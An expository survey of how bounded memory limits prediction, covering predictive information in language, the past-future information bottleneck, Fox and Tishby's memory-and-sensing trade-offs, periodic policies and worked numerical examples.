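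The order of the distant text matters too. When Lufkin and colleagues cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the latest chunk, the predictive information grew more slowly, even though every word was still there. Code and formal mathematical proofs behaved differently from prose. For code, the benefit of doubling the context stayed about level up to a kilobyte and then fell. For proofs, it peaked at a few hundred bytes, so a single power law doesn't describe either code or proofs.

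A model that makes poor use of distant text will underestimate how much information that text contains, so Chen and colleagues argued that the true exponent is probably higher than the one they measured. The raw estimate can also be too high, so Lufkin and colleagues added a second calculation designed to give a lower bound. For books, it gave about 101 bits for passages of 1 kilobyte, 600 for 16 kilobytes and 1,282 for 64 kilobytes. These figures are sample estimates, but they imply an exponent of 0.61, in line with the main result. Shannon estimated that each letter adds 0.6 to 1 bit of fresh randomness, so 64 kilobytes of text contain at least about 40,000 bits, and the 1,282 predictive bits are at most about 3 per cent of that.

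Whether the power law continues indefinitely is less certain. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) finds that higher-order entropies, which give more weight to frequent patterns, are compatible with growth as a power of the logarithm of length. Lufkin and colleagues measured mutual information, which is a different quantity, so both results can be right. The power law describes prose well up to about 100 kilobytes, but no measurement over a finite range can settle which class language belongs to.

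### How much state a language model needs

Chen and colleagues use the growth of predictive information to derive a lower bound on a model's memory. They define a model's *history state* as the smallest set of stored numbers that, together with the current token, determines its predictions. By the data processing inequality, the predictions cannot reflect more information about the past than the history state and the current token contain. If each stored number has limited precision, this amount is at most proportional to the size of the state, plus a constant for the current token. To capture all the predictive information in ever longer texts, a model therefore needs a history state that grows at least as fast as that information.

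Transformers, the usual design for language models, meet this condition automatically because they store a set of numbers for every token they process. Their state grows in proportion to the length of the text, faster than the power law requires. Recurrent networks and state space models such as Mamba compress the text into a state of fixed size, so they can meet the condition only if their designers build larger models for longer texts.

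Chen and colleagues compared GPT-2, an early transformer, with Mamba on texts of 4,096 tokens. A 125-million-parameter GPT-2 and a 130-million-parameter Mamba predicted the early parts of books about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted the later parts better. A 355-million-parameter GPT-2 started behind a 790-million-parameter Mamba and caught up towards the end. On artificial data with a similar growth law, the smaller Mamba models got worse as sequences lengthened, while GPT-2 stayed about the same.

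Chen and colleagues see these results as strong support for their theory. The results go in the direction the theory predicts, but the theoretical limit probably does not explain the gap on books. The estimates from Lufkin and colleagues suggest that the two halves of a 4,096-token text share a few hundred bits of predictive information, and even a small Mamba model can hold far more than that in its state. At the measured rate of growth, predictive information would exceed a state of one million bits only after gigabytes of text, or thousands of books. Mamba more likely falls behind because it has to select what to keep before the later text is available, and does so imperfectly, whereas GPT-2 can go back to every earlier token.

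## Trading predictive accuracy against storage

An agent whose memory is too small to hold all the predictive information in its past must lose some of it. Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives a way to calculate the least predictive information the agent must lose for any amount of storage.

To use the theory, one first chooses a distortion function d(x, m), the penalty for storing the code word m in place of the message x. The rate is the smallest mutual information between messages and code words that keeps the average penalty under a chosen limit. It is the number of bits per message that an ideal code needs when it encodes many messages together. For example, reproducing fair coin tosses exactly takes 1 bit per toss, but half a bit is enough if 11 per cent of the results may be wrong.

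The penalty for errors is hard to choose. A transcript of a speech takes far fewer bits than a recording, but the theory doesn't specify whether losing the speaker's accent counts as an error. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, pointed out that choosing a distortion function means choosing which features matter. They proposed naming a second variable instead and keeping the information about it. The accent can be dropped if that variable is the text of the speech, but it should be kept if the variable is the speaker's identity.

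### The future as the relevant variable

For an agent that has to predict, the second variable is the future. The past–future information bottleneck looks for the memory that maximises

I(M; future) − λ I(past; M)

The first term is the information the memory state carries about the future. The second is the information it retains about the past, which is the measure of capacity here, rather than the number of memory states. The weight λ sets how much storage counts against prediction, in bits of prediction per bit stored. When λ is 1 or more, an empty memory is optimal, because by the data processing inequality a memory can't hold more information about the future than it holds about the past. *Structure or Noise?* (Still and Crutchfield, 2007) arrives at the same problem from rate-distortion theory, where the distortion is the information that past and future still share once the memory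 state is known.

### Deriving the best memory

Let x be a history, m a memory state and y a future. The agent chooses p(m|x), the probability of ending up in memory state m after history x. Let D(x, m) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, in bits, between the forecast from the full history, p(y|x), and the forecast from the memory state, p(y|m).

1. The memory gets its information about the future only from the history. The predictive information it misses is therefore exactly the average of D(x, m). The total predictive information is fixed, so the agent can equally well minimise I(past; M) plus the average of D(x, m)/λ.
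2. A small change in p(m|x) also changes how often the agent uses each memory state, p(m), and what each one predicts, p(y|m). But these are already the values that minimise the total for the given p(m|x), so their small changes have no first-order effect.
3. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one memory state to another must leave the total unchanged. For each history, log₂[p(m|x)/p(m)] + D(x, m)/λ must therefore be the same for every memory state in use.

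Solving the last condition for p(m|x) gives the first of three equations, and the other two follow from the definitions:

p(m|x) = p(m) · 2^(−D(x, m)/λ) / Z(x)

p(m) = Σₓ p(x) p(m|x)

p(y|m) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(m|x) p(x) / p(m)

In the first equation, a history usually leads to a memory state whose forecast is close to its own. λ determines how strict this matching is, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor p(m) gives more probability to memory states that the agent already uses often. The last equation makes the forecast of a memory state the average of the forecasts of the histories that lead to it, weighted by how often they do so. Tishby and colleagues derived the divergence D as the penalty rather than choosing it.

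In the two-state world where the agent sees the state directly, the future depends only on the current state, so the memory can be an exact or noisy copy of it. If the copy is wrong 11 per cent of the time, a memory that holds A gives a forecast of 0.734 for A, compared with the exact forecast of 0.8 after A. The divergence between the exact forecast and the memory's forecast is 0.017 bits if the agent stores the right letter and 0.896 bits if it stores the wrong one. With a storage weight of λ = 0.291, the difference of 0.879 bits makes the right letter 2^(0.879/0.291), or about 8.1, times as likely as the wrong one. These odds of 89 to 11 match the assumed error rate, so the noisy copy solves the equations.

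### Finding it by repeated approximation

Each equation needs the results of the other two, so in general one can't simply work out the answer from them. Tishby and colleagues turned them into an algorithm that adapts an older method for rate-distortion problems, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It needs the joint probabilities of histories and futures, a value of λ and a starting guess for p(m|x). Each round has three steps:

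1. Compute how often the agent uses each memory state, p(m).
2. Compute the forecast that goes with each memory state, p(y|m).
3. Compute new probabilities p(m|x) from these forecasts.

When λ = 0.291 and the starting guess is a copy that is wrong 30 per cent of the time, the first round lowers the error rate to 26.7 per cent and the second to 23.5 per cent. The error rate is 11.5 per cent after ten rounds and settles at 11 per cent.

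No step can increase the quantity that the algorithm minimises, and this quantity can't fall below zero, so the rounds converge, though not necessarily to the best memory. If the algorithm starts with a copy that is wrong exactly half the time, the copy carries no information about the state, so both memory states give the same forecast and the algorithm stays there. If the error rate is only close to 50 per cent, each round multiplies its distance from 50 by about 0.36/λ, where λ is the weight on storage. The algorithm therefore moves away from the useless memory when λ is below 0.36 and back towards it when λ is higher.

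*The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) describes another way the algorithm can get stuck. Once no history leads to a memory state m, p(m) is zero and the algorithm never uses m again. To guard against this, researchers usually start with a penalty on storage so high that all memory states give the same forecast, then lower it gradually. Still and Crutchfield divided the penalty by 1.1 each time and ran the algorithm to convergence before lowering it again. As the penalty falls, memory states that gave the same forecast begin to give different ones.

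The designer has to do all of this work and know the probabilities in advance. It also takes a lot of computation, because the table p(m|x) has a row for every possible history.

### The curve of best predictions

Solving the problem for every value of λ, the weight on storage, gives a curve of the most predictive information a memory can hold for each amount of storage. No memory lies above the curve, and one that wastes storage lies below it. The slope at each point is λ, the extra predictive information gained per unit of added storage.

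In the two-state world, the best memories are noisy copies of the current state. A copy that is wrong with probability e stores 1 − h(e) bits about the past, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. It differs from the next state with probability 0.2 + 0.6e, so it holds 1 − h(0.2 + 0.6e) bits about the future.

| Errors in the copy | Bits stored about the past | Bits about the future |
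|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 31.6% | 0.1 | 0.035 |
| 11% | 0.5 | 0.164 |
| 1.3% | 0.9 | 0.263 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.278 |

The first half bit of memory provides 0.164 bits of information about the future, and the second half bit adds 0.114. The first tenth of a bit provides more than twice as much information as the last tenth.

In any world, the first bits an agent stores add at least as much predictive information as later ones. An agent can flip a fair coin to choose between any two memories and record the result. Its storage and prediction are then the averages of those for the two memories, so the curve never falls below the straight line between two of its points. The curve must therefore be straight or bend downwards. In the two-state world, an agent that flips a coin to decide whether to keep an exact copy or nothing stores half a bit on average and gets 0.139 bits about the future, less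 than the 0.164 bits it gets from the noisy copy.

A single one-bit memory cell does not get smaller when its contents become unreliable, so the saving from storing half a bit instead of one appears when a code handles many cases together. A joint code for 1,000 independent two-state worlds could use about 500 bits and provide close to 164 bits of information about their next states. Exact copies of the states of 500 worlds would take the same storage and provide only 139. *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that the original method's use of mutual information rested on intuition, and that a link to a well-defined coding problem came later. The curve is a limit that a single agent with one small memory may be unable to reach.

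Perfect prediction of a two-state world requires a full bit of memory until the world becomes completely random, when the requirement suddenly drops to zero. Penalizing storage also removes this sudden drop. If the world switches with probability p, the curve of prediction against storage starts with a slope of (1 − 2p)², which is 0.36 in the running example but only 0.0004 when p is 0.49. An agent that requires more than 0.01 bits of prediction for each bit stored should therefore stop remembering the state once p reaches 0.45.

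### Recovering the causal states

The curve reaches the full predictive information when the memory holds the causal states, the classes of histories that give the same probabilities for every future. Still and colleagues proved that their version of the method, optimal causal filtering, finds exactly these classes as the penalty on storage falls towards zero, provided there are enough memory states.

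The proof uses the factor 2^(−D(x, m)/λ). As λ approaches zero, this factor turns even a small difference in divergence into a large ratio of probabilities, so in the limit each history goes with certainty to the memory state with the closest forecast. With enough memory states, every history can have one whose forecast matches its own exactly, so no predictive information is lost.

This leaves open whether the memory also keeps useless distinctions between histories with the same forecast. When each history leads to a single memory state, the number of bits stored is the memory's entropy, H(M). Of all memories that predict perfectly, the causal states have the lowest entropy, C_μ. Any other such memory scores λ(H(M) − C_μ) lower on the agent's objective, so the extra distinctions reduce the score whenever λ, the penalty per stored bit, is positive. When λ is zero, a complete record of the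 past scores as well as the causal states.

Still and colleagues tested the method on processes with known causal states, mostly using histories of three symbols and futures of two. In the *Golden Mean* process, a 0 is always followed by a 1, and after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. A three-symbol history contains 2.25 bits. The method found the two causal states, which keep only 0.92 bits of the history but all of the roughly 0.25 bits it carries about the future.

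The *Even* process produces 1s in unbroken runs of even length, so good prediction depends on whether the current run is odd or even so far. The method found three states instead of the two that matter in the long term. The third comes from the short window, since an agent that has seen only 111 can't tell how long the run is.

The memory is harder to shrink in a process where every third symbol shows whether the two random symbols before it differ. Keeping all the predictive information in three symbols of history takes eight states and all 2.98 bits of that history, which contain 0.23 bits of information about the future. A four-state memory that stores a third as much keeps half of the predictive information. Keeping 90 per cent of it takes 70 per cent of the storage.

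Still and Crutchfield found a process that compresses much better, although it has infinitely many causal states. With histories of five symbols and futures of two, perfect prediction takes six states, but the best smaller memories lose very little:

| Memory states | Bits stored about the past | Predictive information kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.92 | 99.5% |
| 3 | 1.43 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 91% |
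| 1 | 0 | 0% |

They recommend three states as a good compromise. Two of the six exact forecasts stand out from the rest. The three-state memory keeps a state for each of these two and combines the other four, which resemble one another, into a single state.

For the repeating sequence 0011, each stored bit provides exactly one bit about the future, so the curve is a straight line and the first bit improves prediction no more than the second. The best two-state memory in the experiment retained only whether the next two symbols would be equal or different. It treated the choice between 00 and 11, or between 01 and 10, as a coin toss, which shows that a memory that is too small can make a perfectly regular sequence look partly random.

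### Correcting for limited data

These calculations assume known probabilities. If one estimates them from a short record, chance coincidences look like regularities, and the measured information about the future is too high on average. The method then adds memory states to capture noise. Still and colleagues correct for this by subtracting an estimate of the error,

(k^L − 1)/(2 ln 2) · N/n bits,

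where k is the number of possible symbols, L the length of the futures, N the number of memory states and n the number of history–future pairs in the record. They then choose the number of states with the highest corrected information.

A record of 100 binary symbols provides 96 pairs of three-symbol histories and two-symbol futures. For a record of this length, a correction subtracts about 0.023 bits from the measured information for each memory state, so an extra state is worth having only if it adds more than that. With this correction, the method gave two states for the Golden Mean process and three for the Even process, the same numbers as with exact probabilities.

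The correction assumes that the errors in the estimated probabilities are small, and it grows quickly with the length of the forecast. For futures of ten symbols, the same record would give a correction of more than 8 bits per memory state, far more than any state could contribute. The weight λ accounts for scarce storage, but even an agent with unlimited memory would need the correction to avoid learning patterns that aren't there.

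### Features that enter memory one at a time

For most continuous quantities the equations are hard to solve, but they have an exact solution when past and future are jointly Gaussian, as in a linear system driven by Gaussian noise. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, showed that the best memory in this case stores weighted sums of the observed values, with added noise that limits how many bits each sum takes up. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes how Creutzig and colleagues applied this solution to dynamical systems, compressing past inputs to predict future outputs.

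Each weighted sum is a feature of the past. For a mass on a spring, a feature might combine position and velocity. The solution ranks features by ρ, the highest correlation each has with any weighted sum of the future. The first feature has the highest ρ of all, and each later one has the highest ρ among features uncorrelated with those already chosen. Chechik and colleagues proved that a feature enters memory only when the penalty on storage falls below ρ². The two-state world follows the same pattern. Its successive states have a correlation of 0.6, and the memory stays empty until the penalty falls below 0.36, which is 0.6².

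If the agent stores I bits about a single feature, they provide

−½ log₂[1 − ρ²(1 − 2^(−2I))]

bits about the future. Every extra bit cuts the remaining uncertainty about the feature, measured as variance, to a quarter, so each bit has less left to improve than the one before. The gain per bit starts at ρ² and falls towards zero.

Suppose a system has two features, with correlations of 0.9 and 0.6. Each bit stored initially adds 0.81 bits of prediction if it describes the stronger feature and 0.36 if it describes the weaker one, so the memory stores only the stronger feature at first. After 1.46 bits, the gain from the stronger feature has also fallen to 0.36 per bit, and the memory starts storing the weaker one too. By then it holds 0.88 bits about the future.

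*Intuitive dissection of the Gaussian information bottleneck method* (Galstyan, Tjalma and ten Wolde, 2025) describes simply when the new feature enters the memory. It enters when the predictive information still to be gained from the old feature equals all that the new one can ever provide. In this example, both amounts are 0.32 bits. From then on, the best memory divides any extra storage equally between the two features. Any further features enter by the same rule, and each gets an equal share of the storage added after it enters. If two features are equally predictive, they enter together.

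*Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) replaced Shannon's mutual information with two other families of measures and found that features entered memory at the same critical values of the trade-off parameter, and so in the same order, although the best memories themselves changed. Creutzig and Sprekeler showed that the solution resembles slow feature analysis, a method that looks for the quantities in a signal that change most slowly. This makes sense because the current value of a slowly changing quantity usually predicts its future values well.

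### The past an agent no longer has

The bottleneck solution assigns a memory state to each whole history. An agent that receives the history one observation at a time has only its previous memory state and its latest observation, which may not be enough to determine the assigned state.

The sequence 0011 shows how this can happen. If only the next symbol matters, the best one-bit memory holds that symbol, and it predicts perfectly. But suppose the memory holds 0 and a 0 arrives. It could be the first 0 of a pair, in which case another 0 follows, or the second, in which case a 1 follows. The agent can't tell which, because the old memory state and the new symbol are the same in both cases. No update rule can therefore keep this memory correct, even though it is perfect by the bottleneck's measure.

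Some solutions avoid the problem. The noisy copy in the two-state world depends only on the latest observation, so the agent can make a new copy at every step. The two-state memory that Still and colleagues found for 0011 also works, because the next two symbols are equal at every other step.

Chung and Tiomkin (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, measured a related loss in a simulated system of two masses on springs. The standard solution was a matrix that turned the last seven steps of input into a forecast of the next seven steps of output. The method set each of the matrix's 196 entries freely. In a linear system with fixed dynamics, however, an input's effect depends only on how long ago it occurred, which leaves 52 free numbers. The standard solution generally breaks this rule, so no such system can produce its forecasts step by step, and one has to replace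 the matrix with an approximation that such a system can produce.

Chung and Tiomkin instead searched only among matrices that obey the rule. Their method lost very little predictive information compared with the unrestricted optimum and avoided the damage done by the approximation. Over five random input sequences, its typical error in predicting the system's motion was 1.59, against 8.33 for the approximated standard solution. With slightly weaker compression, the errors were 1.36 and 5.65.

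The test covers one small system, but it suggests that the conversion into a working system can impose a far larger penalty than the compression. The guarantee is only that some finite system can produce the forecasts. It does not limit how much information that system carries from one step to the next, which is the limit a bounded agent faces.

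## Updating a limited memory one observation at a time

In Fox and Tishby's 2012 model, the agent updates its memory using only its previous memory state and the latest observation, so it never compresses a whole history. Because the memory state is also the action, the designer can judge an inference policy by the average of d(W_t, M_t), the penalty for being in memory state M_t when the world is in state W_t.

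### Three limits for two channels

Information reaches the new memory state through two channels. One brings it from the old memory state and can carry R_M bits per step, and the other brings it from the senses and can carry R_S bits. Capacity here means mutual information per step, not the number of memory states. Fox and Tishby impose three limits, each on the average over all steps:

I(M_{t−1}; M_t | O_t) ≤ R_M

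I(O_t; M_t | M_{t−1}) ≤ R_S

I(M_{t−1}, O_t; M_t) ≤ R_M + R_S

R_M limits the information that only the old memory can supply, and R_S limits the information that only the observation can supply. But the two sources overlap, because an agent that remembers A already has some reason to expect another A. The agent can carry the shared information over from memory, or forget it and observe it again. Either way, it takes up room in one of the channels, so the total needs its own limit.

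If an agent in the noisy two-state world copies each observation into memory, its new memory state holds 1 bit, of which 0.034 bits were already in the old one. The senses must therefore supply at least 0.966 bits. The remaining 0.034 bits can come through either the senses or the old memory, but the two channels together need a capacity of 1 bit.

### The best rule for a single step

The last step is the easiest to optimise, because no later step will use what the agent stores. The designer needs the joint probabilities of the old memory state and the current world state, which Fox and Tishby call the joint belief. They then put a price on each of the three kinds of information and minimise the expected cost plus the price of the information used. Let λ_M be the price per bit for memory, λ_S for sensing, λ_T for the total, and λ the sum of all three. The best rule for moving from old memory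 state m′ to new memory state m after observation o is

q(m | m′, o) = q̄(m)^(λ_T/λ) · q̄(m | o)^(λ_M/λ) · q̄(m | m′)^(λ_S/λ) · 2^(−d(m)/λ) / Z

Here d(m) is the expected loss of m given m′ and o, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The q̄ terms are averages of the rule itself, giving how often the agent ends up in m overall, after observing o, and after starting from m′. A high penalty on memory gives more weight to q̄(m | o), which moves the rule towards using the observation alone, while a high penalty on sensing moves it towards using the old memory alone.

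Suppose the old memory state is a copy of the previous observation, and only the total information is penalized, at 0.2 units of loss per bit. If the old memory and the new observation are both A, the expected loss is 0.105 for guessing A and 0.895 for guessing B, so the agent is 2^(0.789/0.2), or about 15, times as likely to choose A as B. If the old memory is A and the new observation is B, guessing B lowers the expected loss by only 0.306, so the agent saves information by choosing less carefully, and it picks B only about 2.9 times as often as A.

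To find the rule, the designer starts with a trial rule, computes its averages, puts them into the formula to get a new rule, and repeats. Fox and Tishby proved that this always converges to the best possible rule. The similar algorithm for the past–future information bottleneck has no such guarantee, because changing the rule there also changes the forecast attached to a memory state, and therefore the penalty for using that state. Here the penalties are fixed in advance, since memory state A means a guess of A whatever led to it. The quantity to minimise is therefore convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point.

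### Planning a sequence of steps

At any earlier step, the new memory state also affects what the agent can do later. Fox and Tishby account for this by adding a *cost-to-go* to d(m), which is the expected cost of all later steps, including the price of their information. The formula for the best rule otherwise stays the same. But the cost-to-go depends on the later rules, while the joint belief depends on the earlier ones, so the algorithm has to work through the sequence in both directions:

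1. Choose a starting rule for every step.
2. Go forwards from the first step and compute the joint belief that these rules produce at each step.
3. Go backwards from the last step and find the best rule at each step for its joint belief, combined with either the newly computed later rules or those from the previous round, whichever cost less.
4. Return to the forward pass, and stop when the total cost no longer falls.

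The old rules have to remain available because each new rule was designed for the joint beliefs that the old versions of the earlier rules produced. Once an earlier rule changes, the new versions of the later rules may fit worse than the old ones did. Keeping both versions available ensures that no round raises the total cost.

The designer can do all this before the agent makes any observation, because the joint beliefs follow from the rules and the known probabilities. The agent then receives a complete list of rules, one for each step.

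This algorithm stops at a plan that no change to a single rule can improve, but changing several rules together might still improve it. For example, a lamp shows which of two doors is safe, and an agent has to choose a door two steps later. The penalty is 1 for a wrong choice and 0.1 for each bit that passes into a new memory state. Reading the lamp, keeping the answer for a step and then using it brings a total penalty of 0.3. An agent that ignores the lamp has no penalty for information but has to guess, so its expected penalty is 0.5.

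If the agent ignores the lamp, changing any one rule does not reduce its loss. If it starts reading the lamp but the next rule erases the answer, its loss rises by 0.1 and it still has to guess. If only a later rule changes, so that it preserves memory, the memory contains nothing about the lamp. The algorithm therefore stays at a loss of 0.5, although another plan has a loss of 0.3. Storing a fact helps only if later steps keep and use it, and they can keep it only if an earlier step stored it. This problem does not arise with a single step, because the agent uses the new memory state immediately.

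Fox describes the same trap for agents with one rule for updating memory, the inference policy, and another for acting, the control policy. Storing a fact that the control policy ignores wastes memory, but the control policy can't use a fact that the inference policy doesn't store. Each policy can therefore be the best response to the other even when a different pair would do much better.

Fox and Tishby solved their problems for a series of penalties on information, using each solution as the starting point for the next. They found much better plans when they started with a high penalty and lowered it. This wouldn't help with the lamp, because the algorithm would leave a plan that stores nothing unchanged at any penalty. In later work on linear systems, they instead started with a controller with full memory and gradually raised the penalty.

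### Two simulations

Fox and Tishby first simulated 30 steps of the noisy two-state world and mapped the lowest achievable error rate for different capacities of memory and sensing. The latest observation is always the best guess in this world, so an agent with a full bit of sensing can reach the minimum error rate of 20 per cent without any memory. Memory helps only when the agent can't take in the whole observation.

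The map showed that the agent could trade sensing for memory, or the reverse, and keep the same error rate. The limit on the total of the two always mattered. Over part of the map it was the only limit that did, so one more bit of memory made up for exactly one bit less of sensing.

A calculation for two simple agents shows how memory can replace some sensing. One agent has no memory of earlier steps and copies each observation with an error rate of 4.5 per cent. It needs 0.73 bits of sensing per step and guesses the world state wrongly 22.7 per cent of the time. The other compares each observation with its old guess and, when they disagree, keeps the old guess one time in five. It is also wrong 22.7 per cent of the time, but it needs only 0.62 bits of sensing per step and 0.11 bits of memory.

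The other simulation was a betting problem with three horses and ten races. Each horse had a fitness of 1, 2 or 3, and its chance of winning was proportional to e raised to its fitness. In a race between horses with fitness 3, 2 and 1, their chances would be 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Between races, each horse's fitness could rise or fall by one, each with probability 0.1, as long as it stayed between 1 and 3.

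Before each race, the agent saw only the result of a side race between two horses picked at random, never the fitness values themselves. A horse of fitness 3 beats one of fitness 2 only 73 per cent of the time, so one side race is weak evidence about the two horses in it and no direct evidence about the third. The agent's memory state was a guess at all three values, which gives 27 possible states. The agent divided its bets according to the winning chances its guess implied, and Fox and Tishby scored it by the expected logarithm of its return.

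In this problem, the map of capacities was not convex. Two combinations of memory and sensing could give the same return while a combination halfway between them gave a worse one. Fox and Tishby had proved that this can't happen in a single step, but over a sequence of steps a designer can't assume that the halfway combination will do as well as the other two.

### Remembering or looking again

Fox notes that an agent with little memory may do better to extract the same information from its observations repeatedly. An agent with ample memory can instead predict much of what it will observe and attend only to the surprises. Memory is therefore useful even when the world is fully observable. If observing takes more resources than remembering, the agent can observe less closely and fill in the rest from memory.

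Whether remembering is worthwhile also depends on the quality of the senses. Tottori and Kobayashi (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Resource-Induced Phase Transitions in Estimation Strategies*, studied an agent that tracks a randomly drifting quantity through a noisy sensor. The agent incurs costs for estimation errors and for changing its memory, which also has noise of its own. Its limit is thus the effort of controlling memory, rather than mutual information. They found that using memory can pay only if

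2β²δ / [(1 + 2β)²(1 + 4β)] ≥ 1

where β is the sensor noise relative to the fluctuations of the world. The other ratio, δ, rises with the importance of accurate estimates and falls as memory becomes noisier or more expensive to control. The condition is easiest to meet when β is about 0.8, and even then δ must be at least 22. With more accurate or noisier sensors, δ has to be larger still. An accurate sensor leaves little for memory to add, while a very poor one provides little worth storing. Tottori and Kobayashi point to recent experiments in which people also relied on memory mainly at moderate levels of sensory noise.

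In the two-state world, memory also affects the best guess only when the sensor's accuracy is in a middle range. If the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time, memory never changes the best guess. At 70 per cent, four As in a row outweigh a B that follows them. At 50 per cent, the observations are random, so there is nothing useful to remember.

The result may not carry over to an agent that also steers what it observes. *Theory for Optimal Estimation and Control under Resource Limitations and Its Applications* (2024) finds that such an agent can benefit from memory even when its sensor is extremely noisy, as long as its memory has an intermediate level of noise.

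Tottori and Kobayashi also found that the best agent abruptly switches to using memory. They traced the switch to how strongly the agent writes observations into memory and how strongly it damps fluctuations there. When they held the damping fixed, the best writing strength rose smoothly from zero as accuracy became more important, but when they optimised both settings together, memory use appeared all at once. This resembles the lamp problem, since adjusting one part of the memory may help only if another part changes with it.

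### Memory as another sensor and actuator

Fox reduces retentive agents to reactive ones by treating reading memory as another sensor and writing to it as another actuator. At each step the agent takes in the pair (M_{t−1}, O_t) and outputs the pair (M_t, A_t). The single quantity I(M_{t−1}, O_t; M_t, A_t) measures the information the agent uses in a step, including what it passes to itself through memory.

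The reduction increases the number of possible outputs. An agent with ten memory states and ten actions has 100 pairs to choose from. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (Fox and Tishby, 2015) avoids this by splitting each step into two halves. The agent writes to memory in one half and acts on the world in the other, so it has only 20 outputs.

Learning programs have used the same idea. *Learning Policies with External Memory* describes a program that receives a set of memory bits with each observation and has extra actions for changing them. With enough bits, the best reactive policy for this enlarged problem is also the best policy with memory for the original one. *The act of remembering* (2020) reports that external memories of this kind outperformed LSTMs, a widely used type of neural network with built-in memory, and were faster to train. This approach does not remove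 the trap that Fox describes, because a program still gains little from writing a useful bit until it has learned to read it.

### Linear systems with quadratic cost

The problem is easier when the world changes linearly, the noise is Gaussian, and penalties grow with the square of the deviations and of the control forces. Without limits on information, engineers can design the best estimator and the best controller for such a system separately. Fox and Tishby (2016), in *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part I*, show that this separation generally fails for a memoryless controller with limited information, because the best choice of what to observe and the best way to control depend on each other. With unlimited memory, the estimator and controller can be designed separately even if sensing is limited.

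The best linear controller divides the system's motion into independent patterns, called modes. It uses a mode only when the reduction in loss per bit of information exceeds the penalty per bit. As the penalty falls, the controller uses more modes, starting with the one that reduces the loss most per bit. Features enter the Gaussian information bottleneck in a similar way, but their order depends on how well each one predicts the future.

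In *Minimum-Information LQG Control Part II*, Fox and Tishby (2016) add memory by treating it as a sensor and an actuator. They show that the memory needs to hold only the best estimate of the current world state, so it never needs more numbers than the state has. The estimator and controller still depend on each other, but the mathematics of linear systems provides extra conditions that rule out many, though not all, of the poor solutions in which the agent fails to store something only because it doesn't use it.

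The example has two masses connected by springs and dampers. Its state consists of a position and a velocity for each mass, but the sensors measure only the positions. As the penalty on information fell, the memoryless controller used at most two modes, while the controller with memory eventually used all four. Its second and fourth modes depended on memory, and the control cost dropped suddenly when each was added.

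Around the point where the second mode entered, the algorithm could settle on a controller with one mode or one with two. Which of them was better changed at that point, but the algorithm could still settle on the worse one. With memory, the controller performed almost as well as an unlimited one while using very little information. However, Fox and Tishby considered only linear rules, and Witsenhausen's 1968 counterexample shows that linear rules are not always the best when memory is limited.

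### Why the best policy may be periodic

The 2012 algorithm produces a separate rule for each step. An agent that runs indefinitely can't store an endless list of rules, but it could use the same rule at every step. This loses nothing if the memory holds the exact belief, but it can lose a lot if the memory holds less.

Fox and Tishby's simplest example has two states and two actions, each of which sends the world to one of the states. The agent earns 1 unit whenever the state changes, but its observations reveal nothing. The best fixed rule for an agent without memory is to choose at random, which earns half a unit per step. An agent with one bit of memory can remember its last action and alternate, earning 1 unit per step. An agent that follows a clock can do the same by taking one action at even times and the other at odd times.

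The agent also has to attend to the clock, so Fox and Tishby penalise the mutual information between the time and the action. Suppose the agent takes the scheduled action with probability ½ + x. Its average reward rises by 2x², and for small x the mutual information is also about 2x², measured in natural units of 1.44 bits each. Following the clock is therefore worthwhile when the penalty is less than 1 per natural unit, or 0.69 per bit. At a penalty of 0.5 per bit, the agent follows the schedule about 90 per cent of the time and receives an average reward of about 0.82 per step.

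When the penalty falls to 0.69 per bit, the best policy changes from repeating a single rule to alternating between two. Below that value, the best policy that ignores the time is still to choose at random. The algorithm stays at this random policy if it starts exactly there, but even the slightest disturbance makes it settle on the alternating policy. Fox concludes that planning algorithms must allow for periodic policies if they are to converge reliably when the agent has only partial information.

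A simulated robot showed the same effect with informative sensors. It carried items from one end of a corridor to the other, and each action failed 20 per cent of the time. Its location sensor was right 88 per cent of the time and its load sensor 70 per cent. When the penalty for using information was high, the robot acted largely at random and used its sensors more than the clock. As the penalty fell and the robot's actions became more regular, the clock became better than the load sensor at predicting whether it was carrying something. Its policy then began to repeat every two steps, and later every four. As the penalty approached zero, the robot unloaded on schedule even when its sensors indicated that it was in the wrong place or empty-handed.

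Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2024), in *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs*, calculated how much an agent can gain by cycling through several rules instead of following one. In their example, the agent moves along a chain of positions, choosing between two actions at each one. The right action earns 1 unit and moves it forward, while the wrong one loses 1 unit and sends it back to the start. Several positions look the same, and later rewards count for less. An agent that knows its position earns a total of 10. An agent that acts only on what it currently sees earns 4.02 with the best fixed rule, 7.48 with a cycle of three rules and 9.61 with a cycle of nine.

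Longer cycles are not always better. The best cycle of four rules earns only 6.18, because an agent that repeats every four steps can't in general reproduce a pattern that repeats every three. The best cycle of six earns at least as much as the best cycle of three, because it can run the three-step pattern twice.

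## Agents with a fixed number of memory states

Fox and Tishby limit how much information passes into memory at each step. A digital memory is limited instead by the number of states it can be in. A memory can satisfy one limit while far exceeding the other, so results about one kind of bounded agent may not hold for the other.

### Three measures of a memory's size

For a memory with m states,

log₂ m ≥ H(M) ≥ I(history; M)

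Telling m memory states apart takes log₂ m bits of storage. The entropy of the memory state, H(M), is smaller than this if the agent uses some states more often than others. The mutual information between the memory state and the history is smaller than H(M) if the memory state depends partly on chance, because the random part carries no information about the past.

In the first of three examples, a memory holds an exact copy of the latest toss of a fair coin. In the second, it holds the status of a machine, which is "no fault" 99 per cent of the time and otherwise one of 1,023 equally likely fault codes. In the third, it holds a record of the last ten tosses of a fair coin, but each entry is wrong with probability 0.316.

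| Memory | Storage, log₂ m (bits) | Entropy (bits) | Information about the history (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of one toss | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fault monitor | 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Noisy copies of ten tosses | 10 | 10 | 1 |

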